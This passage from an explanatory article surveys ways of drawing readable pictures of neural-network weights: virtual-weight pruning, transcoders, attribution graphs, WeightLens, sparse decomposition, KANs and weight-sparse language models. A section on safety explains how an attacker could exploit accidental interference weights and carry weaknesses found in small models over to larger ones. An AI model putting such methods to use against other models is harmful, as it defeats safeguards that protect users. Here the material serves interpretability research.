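| Current token or position to the score of each next token | 21 million |
| Current token or position to features | 21 million |
| Features to the score of each next token | 17 million |
| Earlier tokens or positions, through attention, to the score of each next token | 84 million |
| Earlier tokens or positions, through attention, to features | 84 million |
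| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where attention goes | 105 million |

Training could not have set the virtual weights separately, because they all derive from the original model's 2.9 million parameters. Each of these parameters affects many virtual weights, so ablating a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original model.

A model can predict the right token even when the strongest output of each path is wrong. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the feed-forward path to "ATION". "E" doesn't score highest on any path, but it scores fairly high on all three. A reader who looked only at each path's strongest output would miss the actual prediction.

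### Does the weight do anything, and does it help?

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. To calculate it, they list the weight's effects on the scores of all possible next tokens, take the variance of those effects with each token counted according to its probability, and halve the average over the text. For a weight w that affects the score of a single token, this becomes

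effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p(1 − p)]

where s is the signal the connection carries and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. The formula has the same form as Le Cun and colleagues' saliency, with p(1 − p) as the curvature.

Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 200 times as much. The smaller weight matters more because its token's probability is well away from both 0 and 1, while the other token's probability is almost 0.

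Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is ablated, the same ΔL as in the toy network. For a weight that affects the score of a single token, it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × 1(the token is correct)]

The first term is negative for a positive weight, because removing the weight frees some probability for other tokens. The second term is the loss added when the token is right. With w = 3, s = 1 and p = 0.01, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.01 whenever the token is wrong and raises it by about 2.99 whenever the token is right. If p stays the same, the weight helps on average when its token is right more than about once in 300 times.

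The largest weight from "IN" to any next token is the harmful one to "utions", but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case endings that fit the capitalized words where "IN" tends to appear.

Size is a poor way to tell these weights apart because their sizes are all fairly similar. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the maximum.

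### When the largest weights are right

For some features, the large weights are the ones a reader would hope to see. One feature in the tiny model responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the full stop used in East Asian writing and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". These weights are quite helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

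Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down, but other harmful weights remain mixed with the helpful ones near the top. A reader who saw only the magnitudes would find that both features' largest weights promote tokens in a foreign script, and would need to know what text activates each feature to see that this makes sense for only one of them.

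A third feature shows that large weights can mislead for a reason other than superposition. It is active on line breaks, mostly in blocks of code that declare a series of variables. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the total contribution of position is close to constant and works like a bias. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and changes in the two contributions nearly cancel. Across a sample of texts, when one rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993 on average. A reader who saw only the large weights could wrongly conclude that the feature depends on where a line break occurs.

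The weight from the line-break token itself is small and positive, and easy to overlook among thousands of others. Negative weights from other kinds of white space make the feature selective. When the surrounding text is code, line breaks and other white space receive a similar signal through attention, and the negative weights cancel this signal for everything except line breaks. The effectiveness and helpfulness scores both identified these weights, while a picture of the largest positive weights would have left out the whole mechanism.

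### How many virtual weights can go?

Turner and colleagues next removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they hadn't used for training or scoring. The loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32, and the full model has a loss of 3.38, or a perplexity of about 29.4.

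| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 29.4 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 | 29.7 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 | 31.5 |

Removing 70 percent of the weights therefore worsened performance by almost nothing, and removing 85 percent worsened it by less than 0.1 nats. Performance was much worse with only 1 percent of the weights left, which is about as many as the original model has parameters. Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every density. It was also worse within each family, except for the negative weights from features to next tokens.

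In a sample of 1,111 weights spread across the whole range of effectiveness, the most effective were all helpful, while those lower down were a mix of helpful and harmful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This helps anyone who wants to draw just a few dozen connections from the whole model, but the French feature shows that the list for a single feature can still include harmful weights.

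To find out how much a perfect filter could achieve, Turner and colleagues took a random sample of 7,765 weights and measured how much each one helped over a billion tokens. About 48 percent were helpful on average, about 13 percent had no effect, and the rest were harmful, although many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. In total, the helpful weights lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it.

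Keeping every helpful weight would therefore leave about 158 million connections, most of which matter very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4 percent of the weights provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and that the most helpful 13.6 percent provide 99 percent. That is about 8 million and 45 million connections, respectively, in a model that originally had 2.9 million parameters. The estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so the loss after removing them all together could be better or worse.

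### Is the filter at fault, or the choice of units?

Turner and colleagues conclude that better filters won't make this model readable. Helpfulness directly measures a weight's effect on the loss, and by this measure tens of percent of the weights are still worth keeping. Effectiveness already allows pruning to a similar density, so a better score would allow little further pruning. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for describing what the model does.

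The same calculation can take many connections in one set of units and few in another. Suppose a thousand tokens that end a word each make a thousand word-starting tokens more likely. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful, and no filter should remove them. Connecting them through a unit that stands for "a word has just ended" takes only 2,000 weights, a thousand into the unit and a thousand out of it. Turner and colleagues mention word endings, parts of speech and languages as groupings that might simplify their model in this way. They also acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and that the attention heads probably are too.

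They haven't found such units, so this remains a suspicion. The supporting estimate also has a weakness, because it scores each weight with all the others in place. If ten weights do much the same job, each may count as slightly helpful even though two or three would be enough. A filter that judges weights together, like the learned ranking of Arora and colleagues, might then reach a lower density than the estimate suggests. Arora and colleagues tested theirs on the toy network but not on this model. Even if it worked here, the picture would omit connections that the unpruned model uses, as would one based on Optimal Brain Surgeon.

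Better units wouldn't remove all interference. The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs between two ordinary tokens, whose meanings are known, so a flawed transcoder can't be the cause. As long as thousands of units are connected through 256 dimensions, some of the connections between them will be accidental. Interference was the original reason researchers at Anthropic turned from the weights to graphs that explain the model's output for one prompt at a time.

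### Does interference matter for safety?

Whether someone can safely hide interference weights depends on what they are worried about. Olah and colleagues point to a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designed to make a network fail. For alignment, the question of whether a model has learned to pursue the right aims, they think studying the real weights is probably enough. In their view, interference weights are essentially noise, and training did not favour them because they make the loss worse or at least don't improve it.

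They are not fully convinced of this. They write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and fall back on the weaker position that interference weights may matter much less for alignment than real ones. They also think the answer may determine whether anyone can understand a whole model from its weights.

It is hard to be sure that a weight is safe to hide, because an attacker could exploit weights that don't matter on ordinary images. Suppose 50 unrelated features each have an accidental weight of 0.2 to a feature for dogs. An image in which all 50 are faintly present, each with a value of 0.1, adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0 to the dog feature, perhaps as much as a real dog would. Ordinary images almost never contain this combination, so any score that averages over them would rank these weights as useless or slightly harmful. A filter based on such a score would hide the connections that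 the attack uses.

The same limitation affects the argument about alignment. Turner and colleagues averaged helpfulness over a billion tokens of training text. A weight that influences the model only in situations missing from this text looks like an interference weight, no matter what it does in those situations.

Other evidence suggests that interference is more regular than noise. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong et al. (2026) found counterintuitive patterns of interference shared by two small models. They used these patterns to design interventions that predictably changed the behaviour of much larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without access to the larger models' internals. By contrast, the interference weights in the first toy network of Olah and colleagues differed between training runs, though they became more structured with longer training. The features in that network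 were independent, while features in real text are often correlated, which could lead different models to crowd the same features together.

Gong et al. studied interference among the features that units respond to and did not measure virtual weights. If virtual weights follow the same shared patterns, an attacker could find weaknesses in a small public model and use them against a larger one.

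## What can be drawn instead of raw weights?

If better filters can't make the tiny language model readable, we can change what each line in the drawing represents. A line can show the effect a connection has when the network processes one input, a weight between features learned by a separate network, or a weight in a rewritten version of the network. The drawing still leaves out the weakest lines, but their strength is measured by the new quantity instead of the raw weight.

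### Features with fixed connections

Many of these pictures rely on transcoders, the trained substitutes for feed-forward layers that Turner and colleagues used. In the form that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda study in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a transcoder takes the layer's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector e, a row of W_enc, determines what activates it. The feature adds its decoder vector d, a column of W_dec, to the output in proportion to its activation. Training penalizes the squared difference from the real layer's output. It also penalizes the sum of the activations, so only a few features are active at a time.

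The direct effect of one feature on a feature in a later layer then has a simple form:

contribution = z × (d · e′)

Here z is the earlier feature's activation and e′ is the later feature's encoder vector. The product d · e′ is a virtual weight that is the same for every input. In the original network, the signal would pass through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect would have no fixed weight. With a transcoder, one can draw either the whole contribution for one input or the weight alone for all inputs.

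### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows contributions instead of raw weights. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens, and error nodes, which supply the difference between the model's actual feed-forward outputs and the transcoder's reconstruction on that prompt.

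Each line can show a feature's activation multiplied by its weight to another feature. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give a line of strength 1.5. If the activation is 0, no line is drawn, however large the weight. This removes interference weights between features that are never active together.

The error nodes make the graph's activations and outputs match the real model's exactly on the prompt it describes. Without them, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, with ten million features, predicted the same next token as the real model on only half of the test prompts.

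Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and normalization scale factors at their values for this prompt, so that the contributions add up. The graph can therefore show what information attention moved, but not why. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model answers "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the right letters. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

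A short prompt can produce millions of lines. To thin them out, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along all paths. Dropping the weakest lines would work poorly, because a strong line may lead to a feature that hardly affects the answer.

Suppose the output receives 3 from a feature and 1 directly from token X, while the feature receives 4 from token Y and −1 from X. Ignoring signs, the feature supplies three quarters of the output's input and X supplies one quarter, while Y supplies four fifths of the feature's input and X supplies one fifth. Y's influence on the output is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, although no line connects them directly. X's influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4.

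For a whole graph, let A be the table of these shares. Its square A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

A weakness of this score is that it ignores signs, as Garson's algorithm does. Token X contributes 1 directly and −1 through the feature, so removing it would leave the output at 4, but the score still gives it an influence of 0.4. When choosing what to draw, this errs on the side of caution by keeping both cancelling paths. But a high influence doesn't necessarily mean that a token pushed the answer in some direction.

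### The cut-offs in circuit-tracer

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library that makes these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and choose which outputs to explain. By default these are the ten most likely next tokens, or the tokens that together have 95 percent of the probability if there are fewer of those.
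2. Calculate the direct effect of every token, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the chosen outputs.
3. Score the nodes by influence and keep the share that the user sets as the node threshold. With five nodes whose influences are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three.
4. Thin out the lines between the remaining nodes in the same spirit, using the edge threshold. The library's worked example sets it to 0.95, to retain 95 percent of the influence that the lines carry.
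5. Display the result, so that the user can label features and group similar ones.

Raising either threshold shows more of the network, whereas raising a magnitude cut-off shows less. Each threshold sets the share of influence to keep rather than the number of lines, so the graph is smaller when a few nodes dominate and larger when influence is spread out.

Ameisen and colleagues show how pruning a graph reduces its completeness, using one prompt about an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to influential nodes that the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as unexplained.

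| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than this, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines. The researchers made the last and largest reduction by judgement, without a cut-off. They grouped features by hand and picked the parts they found most noteworthy for their published diagrams. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these small diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary features, such as one that detects a maths problem.

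### Why the graph holds for one input

A different prompt activates different features and changes the contributions. It also changes the attention patterns, and therefore the strength of every connection that passes through attention. A feature suppressed to zero doesn't appear, even if its absence explains the answer.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. On one input, that feature may activate a later one. A reader can't infer from this whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether it stays inactive on some texts that contain Polish surnames. One could make graphs for many inputs, but Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine them into a coherent account of a task.

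A partial solution is to keep the weights but limit the features. Ameisen and colleagues took 10,000 addition problems with numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Features for particular numbers fed into others that act as small lookup tables. The picture covers all the problems at once, but only because the researchers chose a narrow subject.

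### Reading a feature from its strongest weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) return to using only the weights in *Circuit Insights*. Their method, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it. They assume that a weight is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others, so they set the cut-off by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a weight exceeds the average.

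WeightLens first calculates the direct weight from every token in the vocabulary to the feature and keeps the tokens with a z-score above 4 in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Then it finds features in earlier layers with a z-score above 3 and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards any that don't activate the feature.

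The last step is essential. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If their weights to a later feature followed a bell curve, about 22 in each earlier layer would have z-scores above 3 by chance. One feature in layer 20 responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it include "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A layer-18 feature with a strong weight to it also responds to "all", so that weight does lead to the right description.

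Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with two sets of descriptions that language models wrote after seeing text that activates each feature. One set came from the public website Neuronpedia, and the other from a method that shows the language model some of the strongest activations. A further language model helped to score them all:

- Clarity is high if texts written to match the description activate the feature.
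- Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on related text than on other text.
- Purity is high if the feature responds to nothing else.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature changes the model's output as the description suggests.

The table gives the averages over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B for which they list scores.

| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | Strongest activations |
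|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens describes something that activates the feature, but it more often misses other things that also activate it. For example, a feature in layer 3 responds to code that draws plots and to the word "receptor". WeightLens found "receptor". It also found a strong connection from a feature for words like "plots", but those words don't activate the layer-3 feature without the surrounding code, so the final check rejected them.

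The method works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It produced a validated description for 59 percent of the features in GPT-2, 33 percent in Gemma and 25 percent in Llama. Descriptions based on activations were also poor for the remaining features, so some of them may be hard to describe.

### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

Transcoders need a lot of training and replace part of the network with an imitation. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite a weight matrix W as a product of two matrices with many zeros:

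W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit. The column holds the unit's input weights, and the row holds its output weights. Each nonzero entry is drawn as a line. These units can save lines in the same way as the unit for "a word has just ended".

The procedure is meant to preserve the output of W on a sample of text while limiting the total number of nonzero entries. It holds one matrix fixed, fits the other, and keeps only the largest entries, then swaps the two and repeats this many times. It still uses a magnitude cut-off, but the remaining entries readjust.

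Yan and colleagues first tried this on a GPT-2 Small matrix with about 2.4 million weights. A version with half as many nonzero numbers, fitted to 16,384 tokens, raised the model's loss by only 0.0009. A version with a quarter as many raised it by 0.008. Transcoders for the same matrix took about two million tokens of training to come as close to the original as the first version did.

To look for circuits, they then ranked the new units by estimated contribution to a task, kept the top ones and ablated the rest. In a task about choosing a larger number, the version with a quarter as many numbers needed 12,303 connections to match its full performance when the ablated units were set to zero, while a transcoder with 3,072 features needed 184,320.

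The gap looks smaller when counted in features. Each transcoder feature here has 3,840 connections (3,072 to inputs and 768 to outputs), so 184,320 connections amount to 48 features. Someone studying them would probably look at what activates each feature rather than draw its weights. The new units average 768 connections each, which is still far too many to draw. Yan and colleagues' method also did better on this matrix when they counted units instead of connections, but the results were mixed when they replaced a whole feed-forward layer, which is what transcoders normally do.

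Rewriting an entire network is harder because the errors accumulate. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, using 32 percent as many numbers, and got a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. As with pruning, a diagram of the retrained version may show a different way of doing the task from the original network's.

The new units aren't unique either. A different text sample, starting point or limit on nonzero entries can produce different units, so a unit that looks meaningful may come from just one of several ways to divide up the same matrix.

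### Learning which connections to keep

Another approach is to train transcoders to have few connections between features. The post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an early attempt on Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers. Each virtual weight gets a switch that is on or off for all inputs. Training adjusts the features and switches together, with a penalty for every switch that is on. It therefore keeps a connection if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty, regardless of the connection's size. This can include negative connections that keep a feature inactive.

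Reconstruction improved with more connections but stayed poor, partly because many features never became active. Many connections made sense. For example, one feature responded to capitalized words after "of", and its strongest inputs came from features for forms of "of". But this feature had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts, where a single general feature would have been enough. The author expected clear gains in readability only below about 20 connections per feature, and doubted that these results gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders.

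### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Yan and colleagues describe several versions of the method. An early one looked for simple components, only a few of which were needed for each input. VPD, the version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, uses components that each read one direction in the input and write one direction in the output. A second network, trained alongside the components, predicts which of them matter for each input.

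The cut-off therefore applies to whole components. If a matrix has 3,000 components and only 20 are needed for a given input, the picture shows those 20, although each may connect to every input and output of the layer. In Yan and colleagues' tests on single matrices, VPD reproduced the original model too poorly for a fair comparison of circuits, so they changed its training objective. VPD's original objective is to match the output of the whole model, so testing it on one matrix may understate how well it works.

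### Does the picture hold for other inputs?

The rewritten matrices of Yan and colleagues have the same connections for every input, but they are fitted most closely to the signals that occur in the sample. The product AB could be much less accurate on unusual text, and Yan and colleagues warn that their circuits may not cover rare cases that matter for safety. They also fitted a version to the weights alone. With a quarter as many numbers as the original matrix, its squared error was 13 percent of the sum of squared weights, compared with 17 percent for the version fitted to text. Hiding the smallest three quarters of the weights would give an error of 28 percent if the weights were normally distributed, and 16 percent if they had a double exponential distribution. But the version fitted to text predicted text better, because it didn't use connections for signals that the model rarely produces.

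The sparsely connected transcoders also have fixed connections, but these were chosen during training by their average value on a sample of text, so a connection needed only in rare situations is likely to be switched off. They use the original model's attention patterns each time they run. Even on familiar text, a transcoder can reach the right output through different steps from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model a puzzle about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven steps between Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal step by step, the cross-layer transcoder leaves those steps out.

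Parameter decomposition gives both a general description of the network and one for a particular input. The full set of components makes up the network's weights, so it applies to every input, but it is far too large to read. The short list of components is readable only because it is specific to one input, and it depends on a selector trained on a sample of text.

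## Can a network be trained so that few weights need hiding?

All the pictures so far leave out part of a finished network. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for this, so it often uses the weights that a picture hides. If the filter is applied during training instead, the network has to learn a solution that works without the hidden weights. Pruning and retraining does this late in the process. Other methods do it from early on, often to get a readable network rather than a small one.

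### Charging for weights

The simplest method adds a penalty for weights to the training loss. With an L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, training minimizes

loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where λ sets the price. The more common penalty on squared weights pulls less and less as a weight shrinks, so few weights reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard on weights of every size and can take them all the way.

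Suppose the best values for four weights are 2.0, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and moving a weight by d from its best value adds ½d² to the loss. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 moves each weight up to 0.2 closer to zero, giving 1.8, −1.3, 0.1 and 0. A squared penalty with the same λ gives about 1.43, −1.07, 0.21 and 0.07, with no zeros. If the third weight has an input of 20 instead of 1, moving it by d adds ½(20d)² to the loss, and the L1 penalty lowers it by 0.0005. The L1 penalty therefore shrinks a weight less when the loss depends on it more, which a cut-off applied to a finished network can't do. But it also shrinks the weights worth keeping, such as the 2.0.

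This idea dates back to at least 1992, when Ishikawa's *モジュール構造ニューラルネットワークの学習* ("Learning of neural networks with a modular structure") built on an earlier method in which link weights are steadily "forgotten". Unnecessary links fade out, leaving a skeleton of the network. Researchers later used this kind of forgetting to find logical rules for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Allerbo (2020), in *Lasso Regularized Neural Networks*, used the L1 penalty to remove redundant parameters and make a network's structure interpretable.

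A network with few connections can still look tangled if its lines cross the whole page. Brain-inspired modular training, the method used in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), therefore gives every neuron a position in space. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, it combines an L1 penalty with a second penalty, which multiplies each weight's magnitude by the distance between the neurons it connects. The second penalty is the same for a weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 as for a weight of 2 over a distance of 1. The procedure also swaps the positions of two neurons when this shortens the total wiring. Both neurons keep their connections, so the network's output doesn't change. Neurons that work on the same part of a task end up close together, and on simple tasks a viewer can see the groups.

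### Networks with functions instead of weights

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, replace each weight with a small function φ that training shapes. This leaves no single number to compare with a cut-off. *KAN* (2024) instead measures a connection by the average magnitude of its output over N examples:

size of φ = (|φ(x₁)| + |φ(x₂)| + … + |φ(x_N)|) / N

If φ multiplies its input by w, this is |w| times the average magnitude of the input. Like the score of Sun and colleagues, it can be high for a small weight if the input is large.

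Training penalizes the sum of these sizes, but that alone did not make KANs sparse enough. *KAN* adds a penalty on entropy, which is lower when a few connections account for most of the total. Four connections of size 1 have the same total as one of size 3.7 and three of size 0.1, but the first arrangement has an entropy of 1.39 and the second 0.35. The second therefore has a lower penalty, and its three weak connections are easy to remove.

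A pruning step then removes whole nodes from the network. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) defines a node's incoming score as the size of its largest incoming connection, and defines its outgoing score similarly. A node stays only if both scores are high enough, because a node with strong inputs and no strong output contributes little.

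This step is still in use. *PH-KAN* (2026), which applies KANs to models of physical systems, runs the training data through the network to find weak connections and nodes, and reports only a limited loss of accuracy after removing them. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) found that compact, accurate networks required both removing connections and choosing the number of layers during training.

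### Cutting after every training step

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models by setting the smallest weights to zero after every training step, starting with none. The density, or fraction of weights kept, then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. Every matrix has the same density.

With every input at 1, the unit with weights 2.0, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.1 has a sum of 0.9. If the cut keeps two weights and sets the others to zero, the sum drops to 0.5. If the right value is 0.9, the next update might raise every weight by 0.1, giving 2.1, −1.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The cut removes the last two again, leaving a sum of 0.7. After one more step, the remaining weights are 2.2 and −1.3, and the sum is back to 0.9. A removed connection can return only if an update makes its weight larger in absolute value than the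 smallest weight the cut would otherwise keep.

Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, the numbers that make up the residual stream at each position. A transformer of this shape has about 400 million weights, so the lowest density, one in a thousand, would leave about 400,000 nonzero. Gao and colleagues also set all but the largest quarter of the signals to zero at many points in the network. They trained the models on Python code generated by larger language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

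One part of the network stays dense, a table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token. Without it, the model would have to use its few weights to memorize which tokens often follow each other. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A diagram of the sparse weights leaves this table out, though the table is simple to interpret.

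### Why magnitude is less of a problem here

Applying a cut-off to a finished network can hide a small weight that matters. If the weight is removed during training instead, the network can still adjust. When the removed weight carried a large signal, the loss rises, and later updates can strengthen other connections or make an earlier unit send a smaller signal through a larger weight. Such a cut disables a unit that computes average brightness from 784 tiny weights, so the network has to compute brightness another way or do without it. Training can also rescale a unit whose incoming weights are small only because its outgoing weights are large.

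The size of a remaining weight still doesn't measure its importance. Each matrix keeps a fixed share of its weights even if fewer would be enough, and Gao and colleagues avoid leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four. They suspect that this minimum keeps some irrelevant neurons in the network. They also think training could explore different sets of connections better, so the remaining ones aren't necessarily the best. But a smoother way of pushing weights to zero, which they also tested, gave slightly worse predictions than the magnitude cut at every density.

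### Finding the circuit for one task

Even 400,000 connections are too many to read, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part of the model that performs one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For example, it has to decide:

- whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark
- whether to close a list with one bracket or two
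- whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow
- whether to open a file for reading or writing, judging by its name.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that performs each task. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node has a mask controlled by a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the method mean-ablates the node, replacing its value with its average over the training data. Training adjusts these numbers to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node kept, while the model's weights stay fixed.

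A switch that jumps from off to on has no useful slope for training to use, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The same switches apply to every prompt and every position in the text, so the resulting circuit, unlike an attribution graph, describes a whole task.

The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The search for good settings took up to 256 pruning runs for each model and task. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final scores, because the circuits were often too confident or not confident enough. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

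Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python code. The advantage held across a range of target losses. It is partly built in, because any group of nodes has fewer nonzero connections in a sparse model. But the number of connections is still worth measuring, because a reader has to follow them.

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. When they switched off the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks collapsed. A later post, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but argues that this kind of pruning can find circuits the original model doesn't really use.

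### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In this task, an opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it form a single token. The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the current position. A positive value favours a closing double quote, and a negative one favours a single quote.

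An attention head normally compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies values from the positions that match best. In this circuit the query is nearly constant, so the keys alone determine which positions the head copies from. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across all their training text. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

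In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, two neurons and two attention channels would have more than 16,000 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 here. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the connections alone, without knowing the task in advance.

Some of its nodes have the same meaning outside the task. Across ordinary code, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues selected this node as a clear example, and other nodes respond to several things.

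### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel is active at every opening bracket, and its head averages this signal over all the text so far. The average measures how deeply the current list is nested. A later attention head is active only when the average is high enough, and then promotes a double closing bracket.

Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model closes the list correctly in both cases. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model will probably choose a single closing bracket by mistake.

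Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full model when they gave it long nested lists. They also predicted the opposite mistake, and got the model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

The researchers used the diagram to predict errors on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit, which is better evidence than a low task loss. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but the failure could have another cause.

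The diagram shows seven nodes and four connections, but the circuit is less isolated than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, with another 1,217 connections. They made up for these by rescaling two of the remaining nodes, and warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used carelessly. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task.

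They only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the name appears again, another head uses the copy to find that place and retrieve the type. The seven attention channels involved have 100 connections.

Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and explaining each one still took about a day.

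### What the method costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for this can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip has to either multiply mostly zeros or use its slower circuits. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they don't think sparse models can ever run as efficiently as dense ones.

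Another drawback is that, in a model of fixed total size, lowering the density makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more possible connections to choose from, but it takes more computing power. Training for longer, on more text, improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

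Gao and colleagues could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit and the need for extra computing power as problems.

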